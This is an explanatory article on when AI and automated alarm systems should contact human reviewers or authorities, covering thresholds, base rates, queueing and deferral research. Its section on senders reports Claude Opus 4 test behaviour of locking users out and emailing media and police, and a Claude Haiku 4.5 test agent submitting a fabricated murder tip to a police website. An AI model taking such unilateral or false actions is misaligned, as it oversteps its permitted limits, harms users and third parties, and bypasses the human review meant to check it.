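# Rate limits and escalation thresholds for AI systems that contact human overseers or authorities

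## How an alarm gets from a machine to a person

An automated alarm system monitors something, such as a server, a hospital patient or a school's security footage, and contacts a person when the readings suggest trouble. Engineers call this step escalation, and use the same word when one person passes the matter to a higher authority. Smoke detectors, heart monitors and the warning lights in chemical plants have alerted people for decades. Some newer systems use artificial intelligence to look for guns in camera footage or scan conversations with a chatbot for threats of violence. Others are AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own and can send an email or fill in a form on a police website.

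A dispatcher who is busy with one alarm cannot look at another, so whoever sets up an AI system that contacts people has to decide how strong the evidence must be before it contacts anyone, how often it may do so, and how fast somebody has to answer. These decisions affect one another. If the system waits for strong evidence, it will send some alarms too late to help, but sending them at the first sign of trouble gives reviewers so many that a real one has to wait behind the others.

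### From detector to response

The chain starts with a detector, which turns what it observes into a score. The score can be a measurement, like the temperature of a tank, or the output of a trained model, like a number for how closely an object in a picture resembles a gun. The system sends an alarm when the score reaches a threshold, which is a set level of evidence or severity. The right threshold depends on how much harm a needless alarm does compared with a missed emergency, and decision theory gives a short formula for this trade-off.

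Many systems then have a limiter, which can hold an alarm back or merge it with others. Prometheus' *Alertmanager*, a program that passes alerts from monitoring software to engineers, does this in several common ways. Suppose a network fault cuts half the copies of a service off from their database. Each copy raises its own alert, and hundreds arrive together. Alertmanager removes duplicates, groups alerts of the same kind, and sends the engineer one notification that lists every affected copy. It can also mute alerts that follow from a larger failure that has already raised an alert (inhibition), or mute chosen alerts for a set period (a silence). An optional cap limits how many alerts of one name may be active at once. When that limit is reached, Alertmanager drops new ones and keeps a count of how many it has dropped. A rate limit in the strict sense instead caps how many alarms a sender,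 or a group of senders, may deliver in a given time.

The choice of limiter matters because grouping alarms keeps information that dropping them would lose. Grafana Labs, whose monitoring software can import Prometheus settings, warns users that careless inhibition rules can silently suppress alerts and make problems harder to detect. Older control rooms limited alarms unintentionally, because each alarm needed its own light, horn and wiring, and panel space was scarce. Adding an alarm often meant giving up an old one. Computers let plants add alarms at almost no cost, and plants soon had alarms on nearly everything.

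Alarms that get through join a queue. The wait depends on utilisation, which is the rate at which work arrives divided by the rate at which reviewers can handle it, and grows steeply as utilisation approaches one. Reviewers can shorten the wait for urgent alarms by triage, which means deciding which alarms to handle first and which not to handle at all. A person then looks at the evidence and dismisses the alarm, acts on it or escalates it. If nobody answers in the time allowed, the system applies a timeout default, which may be to block the action in question, let it go ahead or try the next person on a list. A response, such as making a repair, closing an account or calling the police, comes only after these steps.

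Not every alarm has to interrupt someone. *Monitoring Distributed Systems*, a chapter from Google's handbook for the engineers who keep its services running, sorts alerts into tickets, emails and pages. A page requires a named person's immediate attention, even at night, while a ticket can wait until morning. Google's engineers call a page "a quite expensive use of an employee's time" and say one person can respond with urgency to only a few a day, a working rule based on experience rather than measurement.

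### The basic terms, in one building

In this invented example, a building has 200 flats, a smoke detector in every kitchen, and a caretaker whose phone rings whenever a detector goes off. Over a year the detectors cover 73,000 evenings of cooking, and fires break out on three of them. The base rate, meaning how common the real problem is among all the cases the system looks at, is therefore 3 in 73,000. Two of the fires set off a detector. The third smoulders behind a closed door without setting one off, so it is a miss, meaning a real problem that triggered no alarm. Burnt toast and steam also set off each detector about once a year, causing about 200 false alarms, meaning alarms sent when nothing needed a response.

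The caretaker has now had 202 calls, two of them about fires, so precision, the share of alarms that are real, is about 1%. Yet each detector is fairly accurate, staying quiet on 364 out of 365 evenings without a fire. Precision is low because fires are so rare that even a small error rate, over 73,000 evenings, produces far more false alarms than real ones.

By autumn the caretaker finishes dinner before going to check an alarm. This is alarm fatigue, in which people pay less attention and respond less after many alarms, most of them false or unimportant. In an alarm flood, the problem is instead that too many alarms arrive at once. If one of the fires had filled the stairwell with smoke, forty detectors might have gone off in two minutes, and the caretaker could not have worked out from forty calls which flat was burning. Deduplication would help here because it merges several alarms about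 one event into one. Better detectors would not, since all forty alarms would have been correct.

Similar arithmetic applies in the schools of Baltimore County, Maryland, where a program called Omnilert searches security camera images for guns. The Baltimore Banner's *IG says no bias found* reports that the state's inspector general for education counted 9,500 cameras and found that fewer than 1% of the thousands of alerts since 2023 had required a call to the police. That percentage isn't quite the program's precision, since an alert may correctly identify a gun on an officer's belt without requiring a call. Lon Engel, a lawyer for students who are suing the district, says in WMAR-2 News' *Students sue Baltimore County schools, police* that there are 12 false positives a day. If Engel is right, each camera produces a false alarm only about once in two years on average, but the staff still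 have a dozen pictures a day to check.

Omnilert defended the low threshold to WMAR-2 News, saying it sends anything that could be a firearm to trained people because missing a real gun is the worst outcome. Its system was also in use at Antioch High School in Nashville, where a 17-year-old shot and killed a 16-year-old girl in the cafeteria in January 2025. NDTV's *US School Shooting Survivor Sues AI Gun Detection Company* describes a survivor's lawsuit, which alleges that the system failed to flag the handgun because of known limits such as camera angle, lighting and distance. A lower threshold would not have helped with a weapon that no camera could see properly.

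### Who receives the alarm

The nearest receiver is the system's operator or user, such as an on-call engineer or a person whom an AI agent asks for permission. A mistaken contact takes a minute of that person's time or an hour of their sleep. The receiver usually knows the system, can see what triggered the alarm, and can dismiss it without anyone else hearing about it.

An alarm can also go to a company's review team, whose members look at alarms about other people. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) describes how this works for ChatGPT. Automated systems flag an account or a conversation, and a trained reviewer reads it in context and can dismiss it, act on a breach of the rules, or escalate it. Cases with signs of serious real-world harm get a more in-depth investigation with structured criteria. OpenAI notifies the police when conversations indicate "an imminent and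 credible risk of harm to others", though it applies the criteria flexibly, since a user may never spell out the target, means and timing of an attack. Such a report about a user, which a company chooses to send to an authority, is a referral. Each stage thus requires more evidence than the one before. Frequent errors at the first stage are acceptable because later stages catch them, but OpenAI's account gives no numbers for any stage, so it is impossible to judge how often they do.

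A mistake by a review team does more harm than paging someone needlessly, because a stranger has read a private conversation and the user may have lost an account. But the company still controls the outcome. OpenAI commits in *Transparency & content moderation* to reversing an enforcement action if the user's appeal succeeds. Alarms can also go to families, a level between the review team and the authorities. OpenAI may notify a teenager's parents by email, text message or push notification when its system and its reviewers detect possible signs of acute distress. It doesn't share the conversation itself, but it can't take back the notice once a parent has read it.

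A sender loses all control over an alarm once it reaches an outside authority, such as an emergency line. *Accidental Calls*, from Grand Traverse County, Michigan, tells residents that a 911 call goes through once they press the send button, however fast they hang up. The National 911 Program's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2023) warns that officials may take a hang-up as a sign of an emergency and send responders. A call-taker cannot tell an accidental call from one the caller had to cut short, so someone has to find out which it was. According to the City of Raleigh's *911*, the emergency centre in Raleigh, North Carolina, receives almost 120,000 hang-up calls a year, or more than 300 a day, on top of completed calls. Its staff must contact anyone who hangs up without stating the problem.

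A false alarm at Kenwood High School, in Baltimore County, shows how an alert can keep spreading after its reviewers have cancelled it. On 20 October 2025 Taki Allen, aged 16, was waiting outside the school with friends after football practice, holding a bag of Doritos. Omnilert flagged him with 90% confidence, and the vendor's staff approved the picture and forwarded it, according to the students' complaint as summarised in IBTimes UK's *AI Flags Bag of Doritos as Gun* (2026). According to the official timeline in Baltimore County Public Schools' *October 28, 2025 Staff and Community Update* (2025), the alert went out for review at 7:04 p.m., and by 7:06 two school safety officials and a police representative had looked at it and cancelled it.

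Under the district's procedure, the matter should have ended there, since only validated alerts go to the police. But other staff, including the school's principal, receive the same notifications "for awareness purposes". At 7:17 the principal reported the alert to the police officer assigned to the school, who called the local precinct. Officers arrived at 7:23, responding to a report of a suspicious person with a weapon. According to the complaint, many had their guns drawn, and they handcuffed and searched four teenagers.

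According to the inspector general, the principal had opened the video on a phone and zoomed in on the student's hand, which made it easy to overlook the text message with the cancellation on the small screen. The Baltimore Banner reported that the principal noticed it only after the police had cleared the grounds. The students' lawyers describe the principal's call as an override of the cancellation, and no court has yet ruled on that. Fifteen people had received the original alert, ten of them in the police department, so some of the officers' colleagues had the cancellation too, but it did not reach the officers in the cars. They did receive a screenshot, according to the complaint, and a description that had changed along the way from an object for someone to check into a person with a weapon.

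The inspector general also found that the school system loses control over alert notifications once the police are involved, according to WMAR-2 News' *State officials say AI system didn't discriminate based on color*. The police had their own procedures and no reason to wait for a second message from the school. The teenagers affected had no part in the system and no chance to object before the officers arrived. One such failure among thousands of alerts is little evidence of how often cancellations are missed, but it does show that a review step protects people only if nobody can bypass it. The inspector general therefore recommended that the district reconsider how many people receive the alerts.

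### Who or what sends it

News reports tend not to distinguish between three kinds of sender. A fixed alarm follows a rule that a person wrote, such as paging the engineer if more than a set number of requests fail in five minutes. Anyone can read the rule, predict what will set it off, and change the number. An AI monitor, such as Omnilert or the classifiers that scan ChatGPT conversations, watches the activity of others and flags what its model scores as suspicious. Nobody can fully list in advance what will trigger such a model. In the Kenwood case, the company cited the lighting on the bag, while the inspector general cited the position and angle of the student's hand. Still, people built the channel that carries the monitor's flag and chose who receives it. At Kenwood, a principal and a police officer called the police, not Omnilert.

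When an AI agent contacts someone on its own, the agent itself chooses the recipient, the timing and the wording. BGR's *Claude 4 AI will try to report you to authorities* (2025) quotes Anthropic's description of this behaviour in 2025 tests of its model Claude Opus 4. According to that description, when the model was given a command line, instructions to take initiative and evidence of egregious wrongdoing by its users, it would sometimes lock users out of systems or send bulk emails to the media and law enforcement. Sam Bowman, a researcher at Anthropic, stressed that this was not possible in normal usage. Anthropic worried that the model could act in error, since an agent may have incomplete or misleading information and no one reviews its judgement before it sends the email.

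In July 2026 an AI agent sent a false tip to a Philadelphia police website for unsolved murders. Anthropic had set its model Claude Haiku 4.5 to invent and perform example tasks on randomly selected web pages, one of which belonged to the police site. The model filled in the tip form, writing "I may have information regarding this case" and describing a sighting that never happened. Its instructions forbade it to log in, enter personal data or submit anything destructive, but did not forbid submitting forms, according to The Pulse of NH's *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder*. No detector had scored any evidence, and the model did not have to meet a threshold before sending the tip. Anthropic discovered the tip on 28 September, 72 days after the model sent it, and told the police on 7 October. It also ended the test and added a validation step for future ones, according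 to the police in Hindustan Times' *Anthropic under fire as AI model submits false homicide tip* (2026).

The tip did little harm because the website marked it as spam and it never reached investigators. The filter was on the receiving side, and the police have not explained why it caught a message that was polite, plausible and on topic, so it is hard to know whether the filter would catch another.

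## Deciding whether one alarm is worth sending

The false tip in Philadelphia went out without any threshold. A system that has one needs a number for it, and decision theory derives that number from four quantities. Let p be the probability that the problem is real, B the benefit of a response if it is, c the cost of handling the alarm, and w the cost of the delay that the alarm imposes on other alarms. Someone pays c and w whether or not the problem is real, but B arrives only with probability p. So the alarm is worth sending if

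pB > c + w,

or, dividing by B, if p exceeds (c + w)/B. That fraction is the threshold.

The unit doesn't matter as long as all the costs and benefits share it. Suppose a response to a real problem is worth 500 and handling an alarm costs 5. If the reviewers have nothing else to do, w is zero and the threshold is 5/500, or 1%. An alarm that is 98% likely to be false is then still worth sending. Now suppose a queue has formed, and each new alarm delays the others at a cost of 20. The threshold rises to 25/500, or 5%, and the same alarm is no longer worth sending. (The size of w depends on the reviewers' utilisation.)

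The same rule applies to an AI agent that can act on its own judgement or ask a person. *Act or Escalate?* (DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju, 2026) proves that the agent should ask whenever its probability of being right is below 1 minus the ratio of labour cost to error cost. If a mistake costs four times as much as asking, the agent should ask unless it is at least 75% sure. In the notation above, p is the chance of a mistake, B is the cost of the mistake that the person prevents, and w is zero.

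### Trading misses for false alarms

Signal detection theory describes the effects of moving a threshold. Real problems tend to score higher than harmless cases, but the two groups overlap, so any threshold within the overlap leaves some real problems below it and some harmless cases above it.

Suppose a detector gives harmless cases an average score of 0 and real problems an average score of 2, with scores in each group normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. A threshold of 1 misses 16% of real problems and flags 16% of harmless cases. Raising the threshold to 2 flags only about 2% of harmless cases but misses half of real problems. Lowering it to 0 misses only about 2% of real problems but flags half of harmless cases. Only a better detector reduces both errors. If real problems scored 3 on average, a threshold of 1.5 would reduce both error rates to about 7%.

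Plotting the two error rates for every possible threshold gives a receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve. *Attention-Sensitive Alerting* (Horvitz, Jacobs and Hovel, 2013; first appeared in 1999) includes one for a program that sorted email into urgent and less urgent messages, using 250 test messages of each kind. The curve shows which combinations of error rates a detector can achieve, but not which one to choose, because that depends on B, c and w. Two teams with the same detector can therefore sensibly set different thresholds.

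### When the danger is rare

Neither error rate reflects how rare the danger is, and that rarity kept the precision of the caretaker's smoke alarms down to about 1%. Suppose a company screens 10 million conversations, 100 of them dangerous, with a detector that catches 99% of the dangerous ones and wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest. It flags 99 dangerous conversations and about 10,000 harmless ones, so its precision is also about 1%.

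With B at 500 and c at 5, reviewing all 10,099 flags costs about 50,500 and brings a benefit of 49,500, a small loss. The company still shouldn't switch the detector off, because the rule applies to each alarm rather than to the average alarm, and flags with high scores are much more likely to be real than flags that barely qualified. Raising the threshold would drop the weakest flags and leave a set worth reviewing.

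In *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000), Axelsson studied this problem in software that detects break-ins on computer networks. He used the example of a small network that records 1,000,000 log entries a day and suffers two intrusions, each leaving traces in ten entries. Even if the software caught every intrusion, it could flag only about 1 in 100,000 harmless entries for two thirds of its alarms to be real. At that false alarm rate, catching only 70% of the intrusions would still leave 58% of the alarms real. When the danger is rare, precision depends far more on the false alarm rate than on the detection rate. In the example of the 10 million conversations, catching the one dangerous conversation that was missed would leave precision at 1%, while cutting wrong flags from 0.1% to 0.01% would raise it to 9%.

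Axelsson's inputs are assumptions about a typical network, and no experiments had shown how many false alarms security staff would tolerate. The arithmetic doesn't depend on their tolerance, and the problem remains. Erbacher (2022), in *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity*, found that the field still lacked a clear idea of how low a false alarm rate has to be.

A second check can greatly increase precision. Suppose another detector with the same error rates looks only at the 10,099 flagged conversations, and its errors are independent of the first detector's. It passes 98 of the 99 dangerous conversations and only about 10 of the harmless ones, so precision rises from 1% to 91%, with one more dangerous conversation missed. Even a crude check that passes 90% of the dangerous conversations and 5% of the harmless ones would raise precision to 15%.

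A company can multiply two detectors' error rates together only if their errors are independent, and two models trained on similar examples probably make many of the same errors. If both misclassify a novelist's murder scene as a plan, the second will pass many of the false alarms the first one raised. If it passes half of them, precision will be only 2%. The company therefore has to measure how the second detector performs on the cases the first one flagged.

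### What an interruption costs

So far c has been a fixed number, but an alarm that takes a few seconds of an idle person's time can make a busy person lose their train of thought. Horvitz and colleagues at Microsoft built software to estimate how disruptive an interruption would be. It used the user's calendar, keyboard and mouse activity, and the sound in the office to estimate how likely the user was to be doing various things, such as writing, browsing or attending a meeting. It then averaged the disruption over those possibilities.

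People check their email now and then without prompting, so an alert only saves the time until the user would have looked anyway. Its benefit, B, is that time multiplied by the harm done by each hour of delay. B is the improvement over sending nothing, which can be much smaller than the full harm of the problem.

Suppose a server fault does damage of 10 an hour. During the day, an engineer would look at the dashboard within two hours anyway, so B is 20, and if c is 5, the threshold is 25%. At night, nobody would look for eight hours, so B is 80. Even if c rises to 12 because the alarm wakes the engineer, the threshold falls to 15%. Raising the threshold at night to spare the engineer would therefore be a mistake in this case.

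The method also gives a reason to combine alerts. If three messages are each worth 3 units to the reader and an interruption does 5 units of harm, none of them justifies an alert on its own. A single alert about all three might do 7 units of harm because it takes longer to read, but it is worth 9, so sending it is justified. Horvitz and colleagues caution that adding values this way overstates the total when the messages are about the same thing.

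Their evidence is stronger for the benefit side of the comparison than for the cost side. The program's urgency estimates for 200 emails had a correlation of 0.9 with scores assigned by hand, but one of the researchers did the scoring. Methods for measuring the cost of an interruption were still under development. Another system, described in *Coordinates* (2013), let users attach a dollar value to being interrupted in different kinds of meeting and at different times of day. *Intelligent Notification Systems* (2017), a survey of the field, cites research in which some people didn't mind interruptions at work and others found them seriously disruptive, so a single c for a whole team will be wrong for many of its members.

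### Learning which cases to hand over

The threshold formula also assumes that the recipient will handle the alarm well. If a reviewer recognises only one real emergency in five, the expected benefit of an alarm falls from 500 to 100 and the threshold rises from 1% to 5%, as it did when the queue was long.

Older methods, which go back to work by C. K. Chow in 1970, let a model decline to answer whenever its confidence was low, regardless of how well the person deciding instead would do. *Predict Responsibly* (Madras, Pitassi and Zemel, 2018) proposed "learning to defer", in which training also takes account of that person. A model should keep even a case it is unsure about if the person would probably do worse. In the paper's experiments, learning to defer made the whole system more accurate or fairer, even when the people involved were inconsistent or biased.

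Training such a system means reducing the number of mistakes the model and person make together. This is awkward because that number changes in jumps, and standard training methods need something smoother. *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert* (Mozannar and Sontag, 2020) constructs a smooth substitute that is consistent, meaning that minimising it leads to the best possible rule as the data grows.

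None of this limits how many cases a person receives. If one analyst were better than the model and every colleague at everything, the best rule would send that analyst every case. *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints* (Alves, Leitão and colleagues, 2024) addresses this with a system called DeCCaF. One model estimates the probability of fraud, and another estimates how likely each analyst is to judge a given case correctly. An optimiser then assigns a whole batch of cases at once, minimising the expected cost of errors while keeping each analyst within their limit.

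In tests on alerts about bank account applications, with nine simulated analysts, DeCCaF cut the cost of errors by 8.4% on average. It beat the alternatives in five of the six scenarios. In the sixth, where wrongly rejecting a customer counted for very little, it did no better than assigning cases at random. Simulated analysts don't tire or change their habits, so real teams might gain less. The researchers also noted that the best analysts might get the hardest cases and then look worse in performance reviews.

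DeCCaF treats capacity as a fixed quota, whereas *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues, 2026) counts the delay each review causes for later cases. Its result is very close to the threshold formula. A language model answers questions and can send any of them to a human expert. The best policy is to send a question only if the expected penalty for a wrong answer exceeds the penalty for a review plus the extra delay for later cases (w). In the main experiments, the penalty was 1 for a wrong answer and 0.25 for a review. Without a queue, the model should ask for a review whenever its chance of error is above 25%. Once delay counts, the paper's formula gives a threshold of at least about 31%, which rises as the backlog grows. When eight cases are waiting, the queue is full and the model has to answer alone.

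This work assumes that the expert is always right and always equally good, but other recent methods relax those assumptions. *Learning to Assign Prediction Tasks to Agents with Capacity Constraints* (2026) describes a system that learns what each person is good at as it assigns tasks, while keeping to each person's long-run limit. *Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts* (2026) covers experts whose availability and accuracy change over time, and *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (2026) covers reviewers whose performance changes as their workload accumulates.

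### When the probability is wrong

All these rules need p to be calibrated, meaning that about 10% of the cases to which the model assigns 10% turn out to be real. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju prove that a consistent bias in either direction leads to worse decisions, because it has the same effect as using the wrong threshold: an overconfident agent asks too rarely and an underconfident one too often.

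Their experiments suggest that such biases are common. Eight language models predicted things like hotel cancellations and loan approvals, then chose whether to act on each prediction or pass it to a person. In 66% of the comparisons, a model's choices implied a higher accuracy than it had. The accuracy at which a model would pass half its cases to a person ranged from 53% to over 100%. A figure over 100% means that, on the fitted trend, the model would pass more than half its cases to a person even if it were always right. Neither a model's size nor its maker predicted where it fell in this range. Most of the models were small or old by the standards of late 2026, so the exact figures may not hold for the newest ones.

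DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju trained one of the models to apply the formula almost perfectly when the prompt stated how accurate the prediction was. Without that information, the model made up a figure, usually one that was too high. It then chose correctly only 48% to 68% of the time when a mistake counted four times as heavily as asking.

Shaikh (2026), in *Knowing When to Ask for Help*, reaches a similar conclusion mathematically for a small model that can hand its task to a larger one. Better calibration reduces losses more than a cleverer decision rule does, and the small model does the most damage when it is confident and wrong. Saketos and colleagues measured the effect of poor calibration, using the agreement among 20 answers from the same model as its confidence score. On medical exam questions the score was almost useless, and even when all 20 answers agreed, the models were right only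 68% to 79% of the time. Treating the score as a true probability led to 20 to 65 times as much avoidable loss as their best method, which learned the real accuracy from expert reviews.

A system that learns from reviews finds out whether an answer was right only if it asked for a review. If a few lucky results lead it to treat a type of case as safe, it stops asking and never gets the evidence that would correct it. Saketos and colleagues avoid this by assuming the worst about any type of case with few reviews, so that more of those cases go to the expert at first. An alarm system has the same problem, since reviewers see the false alarms but not the misses. Checking a random sample of unflagged cases would help, although when only 100 conversations in 10 million are dangerous, the sample would have to be very large to contain even one.

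Low thresholds make it harder to decide whether an alarm is worth sending. If a model assigns a 1% probability of danger to each of 1,000 conversations and reviewers find five real dangers instead of the expected ten, the model may be overestimating the risk by a factor of two, or the difference may be chance. If the threshold is 1%, a twofold overestimate would mean that none of those alarms were worth sending.

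### Who decides what a response is worth

Better data can improve p, but B is partly a value judgement, and some people set it very high. *Living-off-the-Land Abuse Detection Using Natural Language Processing and Supervised Learning* (2022) describes a detector for malicious computer commands that produced far more false alarms than its developers expected. They still preferred having analysts sift through them to missing an attack, much as Omnilert defended its low threshold for guns. In content moderation, the balance can be quite different. *LLM Performance Predictors* (2026) sets the cost of a human review at about 0.64 of the cost of a moderation error. By the formula, a case should go to a person only if the model is more than 64% likely to be wrong. That threshold is 64 times the one in the opening example, and the difference is unrelated to the quality of the detector.

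Organisations that never discuss B still choose a value for it implicitly. The fraud data that Alves and colleagues used came with a common kind of target, which was to catch as much fraud as possible while wrongly rejecting no more than 5% of honest applicants. They calculated that this amounts to treating a wrongly rejected customer as 0.057 times as bad as a missed fraud, so about 18 wrongly rejected customers count as much as one missed fraud. A bank's managers or customers could debate that ratio once it is stated.

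Part of the disagreement is about whose losses to count. The formula uses the same c for every alarm, but a false alarm can also hurt someone who would otherwise have been left alone, like the teenagers whom the police handcuffed at Kenwood High School. If h is this extra harm, which occurs only when the alarm is false, the threshold becomes (c + w + h)/(B + h). With B at 500, c at 5, w at zero and h at 100, it rises from 1% to 17.5%. This is a reason to demand more evidence at each successive stage, as OpenAI does. A threshold near 1% can make sense for sending a conversation to a reviewer, but not for calling the police. A company that counts only its own staff time will set the threshold for calling the police too low.

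### Waiting for more evidence

Besides sending an alarm or staying silent, a system with weak evidence can wait for more. Shaikh treats this as a problem of optimal stopping, the mathematics of when to stop gathering information and act. Waiting has value even if the probability is as likely to go up as down, because the next piece of evidence may resolve the question without a hand-over. The right threshold therefore changes as less evidence remains to come.

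In Shaikh's model the penalty for a wrong answer is the same whenever the hand-over happens, and each step of waiting adds only a small penalty for computing. In an emergency, waiting can also make the response less useful. Suppose a monitor puts the probability of a real threat at 2%, with B at 500, c at 5 and no queue, and that waiting an hour would reveal for certain whether the threat is real. Sending the alarm now has an expected net value of 5. If the response would be just as useful in an hour, waiting has an expected net value of 9.9, because there is a 98% chance that the system would avoid a pointless alarm. If the delay cuts the benefit to 250, the value of waiting falls to 4.9, so sending the alarm at once is slightly better.

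In general, waiting for a definite answer is worthwhile only if p times the benefit lost through delay is less than (1 − p) times c. When p is 2%, the system can lose almost half the benefit and still be right to wait, but when p is 20%, it can lose only 4%. Strong evidence is therefore a reason to stop investigating and send the alarm, even though a little more checking might show it to be false. The calculation also overstates the value of waiting, since an extra hour rarely brings certainty. But if h is large, avoiding a false alarm is worth much more, and a pause to check can be justified even when p is fairly high.

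## Waiting lines, priorities and rate limits

The threshold for sending an alarm rises with w, the cost of the delay that the alarm imposes on others. Queueing theory, the mathematics of waiting lines, gives a way to estimate that delay. In its simplest model, M/M/1, one reviewer takes alarms in order of arrival. Alarms arrive at random and independently of one another, at an average of λ an hour. The reviewer can handle μ an hour on average, though some reviews take much longer than others (their lengths follow an exponential distribution). Utilisation, written ρ, is λ/μ. As long as it stays below one, the mean wait before a review begins is

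ρ/(μ − λ).

Suppose the reviewer handles 12 alarms an hour, or one every 5 minutes. At 6 arrivals an hour, ρ is 0.5 and μ − λ is 6, so the mean wait is a twelfth of an hour, or 5 minutes. At 11 an hour it is 55 minutes, and at 11.5 it is 115 minutes, so half an alarm more per hour more than doubles the wait. At 12 or more, the queue grows without limit. It does so even at exactly 12 because the reviewer cannot work ahead in a quiet spell to make up for a busy one.

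The same model gives the total delay that one more alarm causes for the others, which is λ/(μ − λ)² hours.

| Alarms an hour | Utilisation | Mean wait | Delay one more alarm causes the others, in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 50% | 5 minutes | 10 minutes |
| 9 | 75% | 15 minutes | 1 hour |
| 11 | 92% | 55 minutes | 11 hours |
| 11.5 | 96% | 115 minutes | 46 hours |

A 5-minute task can cause eleven hours of delay in total because it adds 5 minutes to the wait of every alarm that arrives before the queue next empties. At 11 alarms an hour, the queue takes about 12 hours on average to empty. If an hour of delay to one alarm costs 2 units, the delay cost w is about a third of a unit at 6 alarms an hour and 22 units at 11. With a benefit of 500 and a handling cost of 5, as in the earlier examples, the threshold rises from about 1% to 5.4%. A fixed threshold is therefore wrong for at least part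 of any day when traffic varies.

A reviewer's speed also depends on the later work that mistakes create. *Queue & AI* (2026), a model of workplaces that pass some tasks to AI, counts both the time people spend checking the AI's drafts and the expected rework from errors they miss. AI relieves an overloaded team only if checking and rework together take less time than doing the task by hand. Suppose reviewing an alarm takes 5 minutes, but one review in ten goes wrong and takes the same reviewer another 30 minutes. The average is then 8 minutes, and capacity falls from 12 alarms an hour to 7.5. If 9 alarms arrive an hour, the reviewer would seem to be at 75% of capacity when only the initial reviews are counted, but the queue would grow without limit.

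### Several reviewers, and alarms that arrive together

Sharing one queue among several reviewers shortens the wait because no reviewer sits idle while alarms wait for a colleague. In the extended model, M/M/c, c reviewers take alarms from a single line, and the mean wait is the probability of having to wait divided by cμ − λ. Two reviewers who receive 22 alarms an hour are as busy as one who receives 11, but the mean wait is 26 minutes instead of 55. With ten reviewers and 110 alarms an hour, it is about 4 minutes.

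Both models assume that alarms arrive independently, which is wrong when one event sets off many of them. Suppose 60 alarms arrive together every ten hours. The average is 6 an hour, for which the M/M/1 formula gives a wait of 5 minutes. But the first alarm doesn't wait, the last waits 295 minutes, and the average wait is about two and a half hours. The reviewer is then idle for the next five hours, so anyone who looked only at utilisation would conclude that the team had plenty of spare capacity.

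On 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut power to about a third of San Francisco, where Waymo runs driverless taxis. The cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but occasionally ask a remote employee to confirm. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), they crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions that day, but the outage caused a spike in confirmation requests and a backlog. KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) reports that more than 1,500 cars were immobile for two minutes or more. Waymo told the city's supervisors in March 2026 that it had 70 remote operators for about 3,000 vehicles nationwide. Even if all 70 had been on duty and handling only San Francisco, 1,500 simultaneous requests would have meant about 21 per operator.

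Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving cars at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune (2025) that this looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a fault in the cars' software. The rule about asking for confirmation dated from Waymo's early deployment and had worked in smaller outages. Waymo also said that it could add remote assistance as demand rose, but it did not tell the supervisors how many staff it had added to handle surges. Bringing in extra staff takes time, so a team that needs an hour to double in size must handle the first hour of a surge with the staff it already has.

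### Who goes first

Serving urgent alarms first helps them without adding any staff. Suppose a tenth of the 11 alarms an hour are urgent, and the reviewer finishes the current review and then takes any urgent alarm that is waiting. Let ρᵤ be the utilisation from urgent alarms alone, here 1.1/12, or about 9%. An urgent alarm waits on average

(ρ/μ)/(1 − ρᵤ),

which is about 5 minutes. The wait for the rest is that figure divided by 1 − ρ, or about 61 minutes. The average over all alarms is still 55 minutes. Fifty minutes less for each urgent alarm costs each of the others only about 6 minutes more, because there are nine times as many of them.

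A stricter rule makes the reviewer interrupt a non-urgent case as soon as an urgent one arrives. In *Strategic Queues with Priority Classes* (2025), high-priority customers are unaffected by the others, who receive service only when no high-priority customer is present. In the example, this rule reduces the urgent wait to about 30 seconds and leaves the non-urgent wait at about 61 minutes. These figures assume that the reviewer can resume an interrupted case without loss. A reviewer who has to reread a long conversation works more slowly overall, and at 92% utilisation even a small loss of speed makes the queue much longer.

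With more kinds of alarm, the ranking should account for handling time as well as severity. The cμ rule multiplies the harm from each minute of delay (c) by the rate at which reviewers can handle that kind of alarm (μ), and puts the highest product first. (The c here is not the handling cost in the threshold formula or the number of reviewers.) Suppose delaying one alarm causes 10 units of harm a minute and the alarm takes 20 minutes to handle, while delaying another causes 2 units a minute and it takes 2 minutes. Handling the severe one first delays the other by 20 minutes, which causes 40 units of harm. The reverse order delays the severe one by 2 minutes and causes 20 units, so the smaller task should go first.

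*Some parametrized dynamic priority policies for 2-class M/G/1 queues* (2018) derives an equivalent rule for one server and two classes of customer, with service times of any distribution. When each class's mean wait has a fixed weight, no other order gives a lower weighted total. If delay becomes more harmful over time, a generalised version of the rule uses the harm that the next minute of waiting would do. An ordinary alarm that has waited long enough can then go ahead of a new urgent one.

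These rules also treat each alarm as a separate task, but in Waymo's backlog some robotaxis were blocking others. A post from Stanford's Center for Internet and Society notes that clearing such gridlock could require freeing particular cars before others, which is difficult if remote assistance treats each car as independent. The rules should therefore count delay as more harmful for a car at the front of a blocked line than for an identical car at the back.

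### When the urgency is wrong

In practice a classifier often estimates how urgent an alarm is, and its mistakes change the best order for handling alarms. *Design and Scheduling of an AI-based Queueing System* (Lee, Namkoong and Zeng, 2024) studies this problem in content moderation, where reviewers remove posts such as hate speech and a delay lets the harm continue. A naive version of the rule treats the classifier's labels as correct. The paper's corrected version uses the classifier's known error rates to work out the mix of cases behind each label, then averages the harm from delay over that mix.

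For example, suppose a minute's delay causes 20 units of harm for a threat of violence, 5 for harassment and 1 for an insult, and all take equally long to review. If only a tenth of the posts that the classifier labels as threats are threats, and the rest are insults, a minute's delay to a post with that label causes 2.9 units of harm on average. The naive rule would put the post first, but the corrected rule puts it behind posts with the harassment label, assuming that label is reliable.

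Lee and colleagues prove that their rule comes close to the lowest possible queueing cost for a given classifier as the system approaches full capacity. In a simulation built from real online comments, it did significantly better than the best of 672 configurations of a deep reinforcement learning system, which learns the order by trial and error. They also found that two equally accurate classifiers can lead to quite different queueing costs, so a company that picks a triage model by accuracy alone may choose the wrong one.

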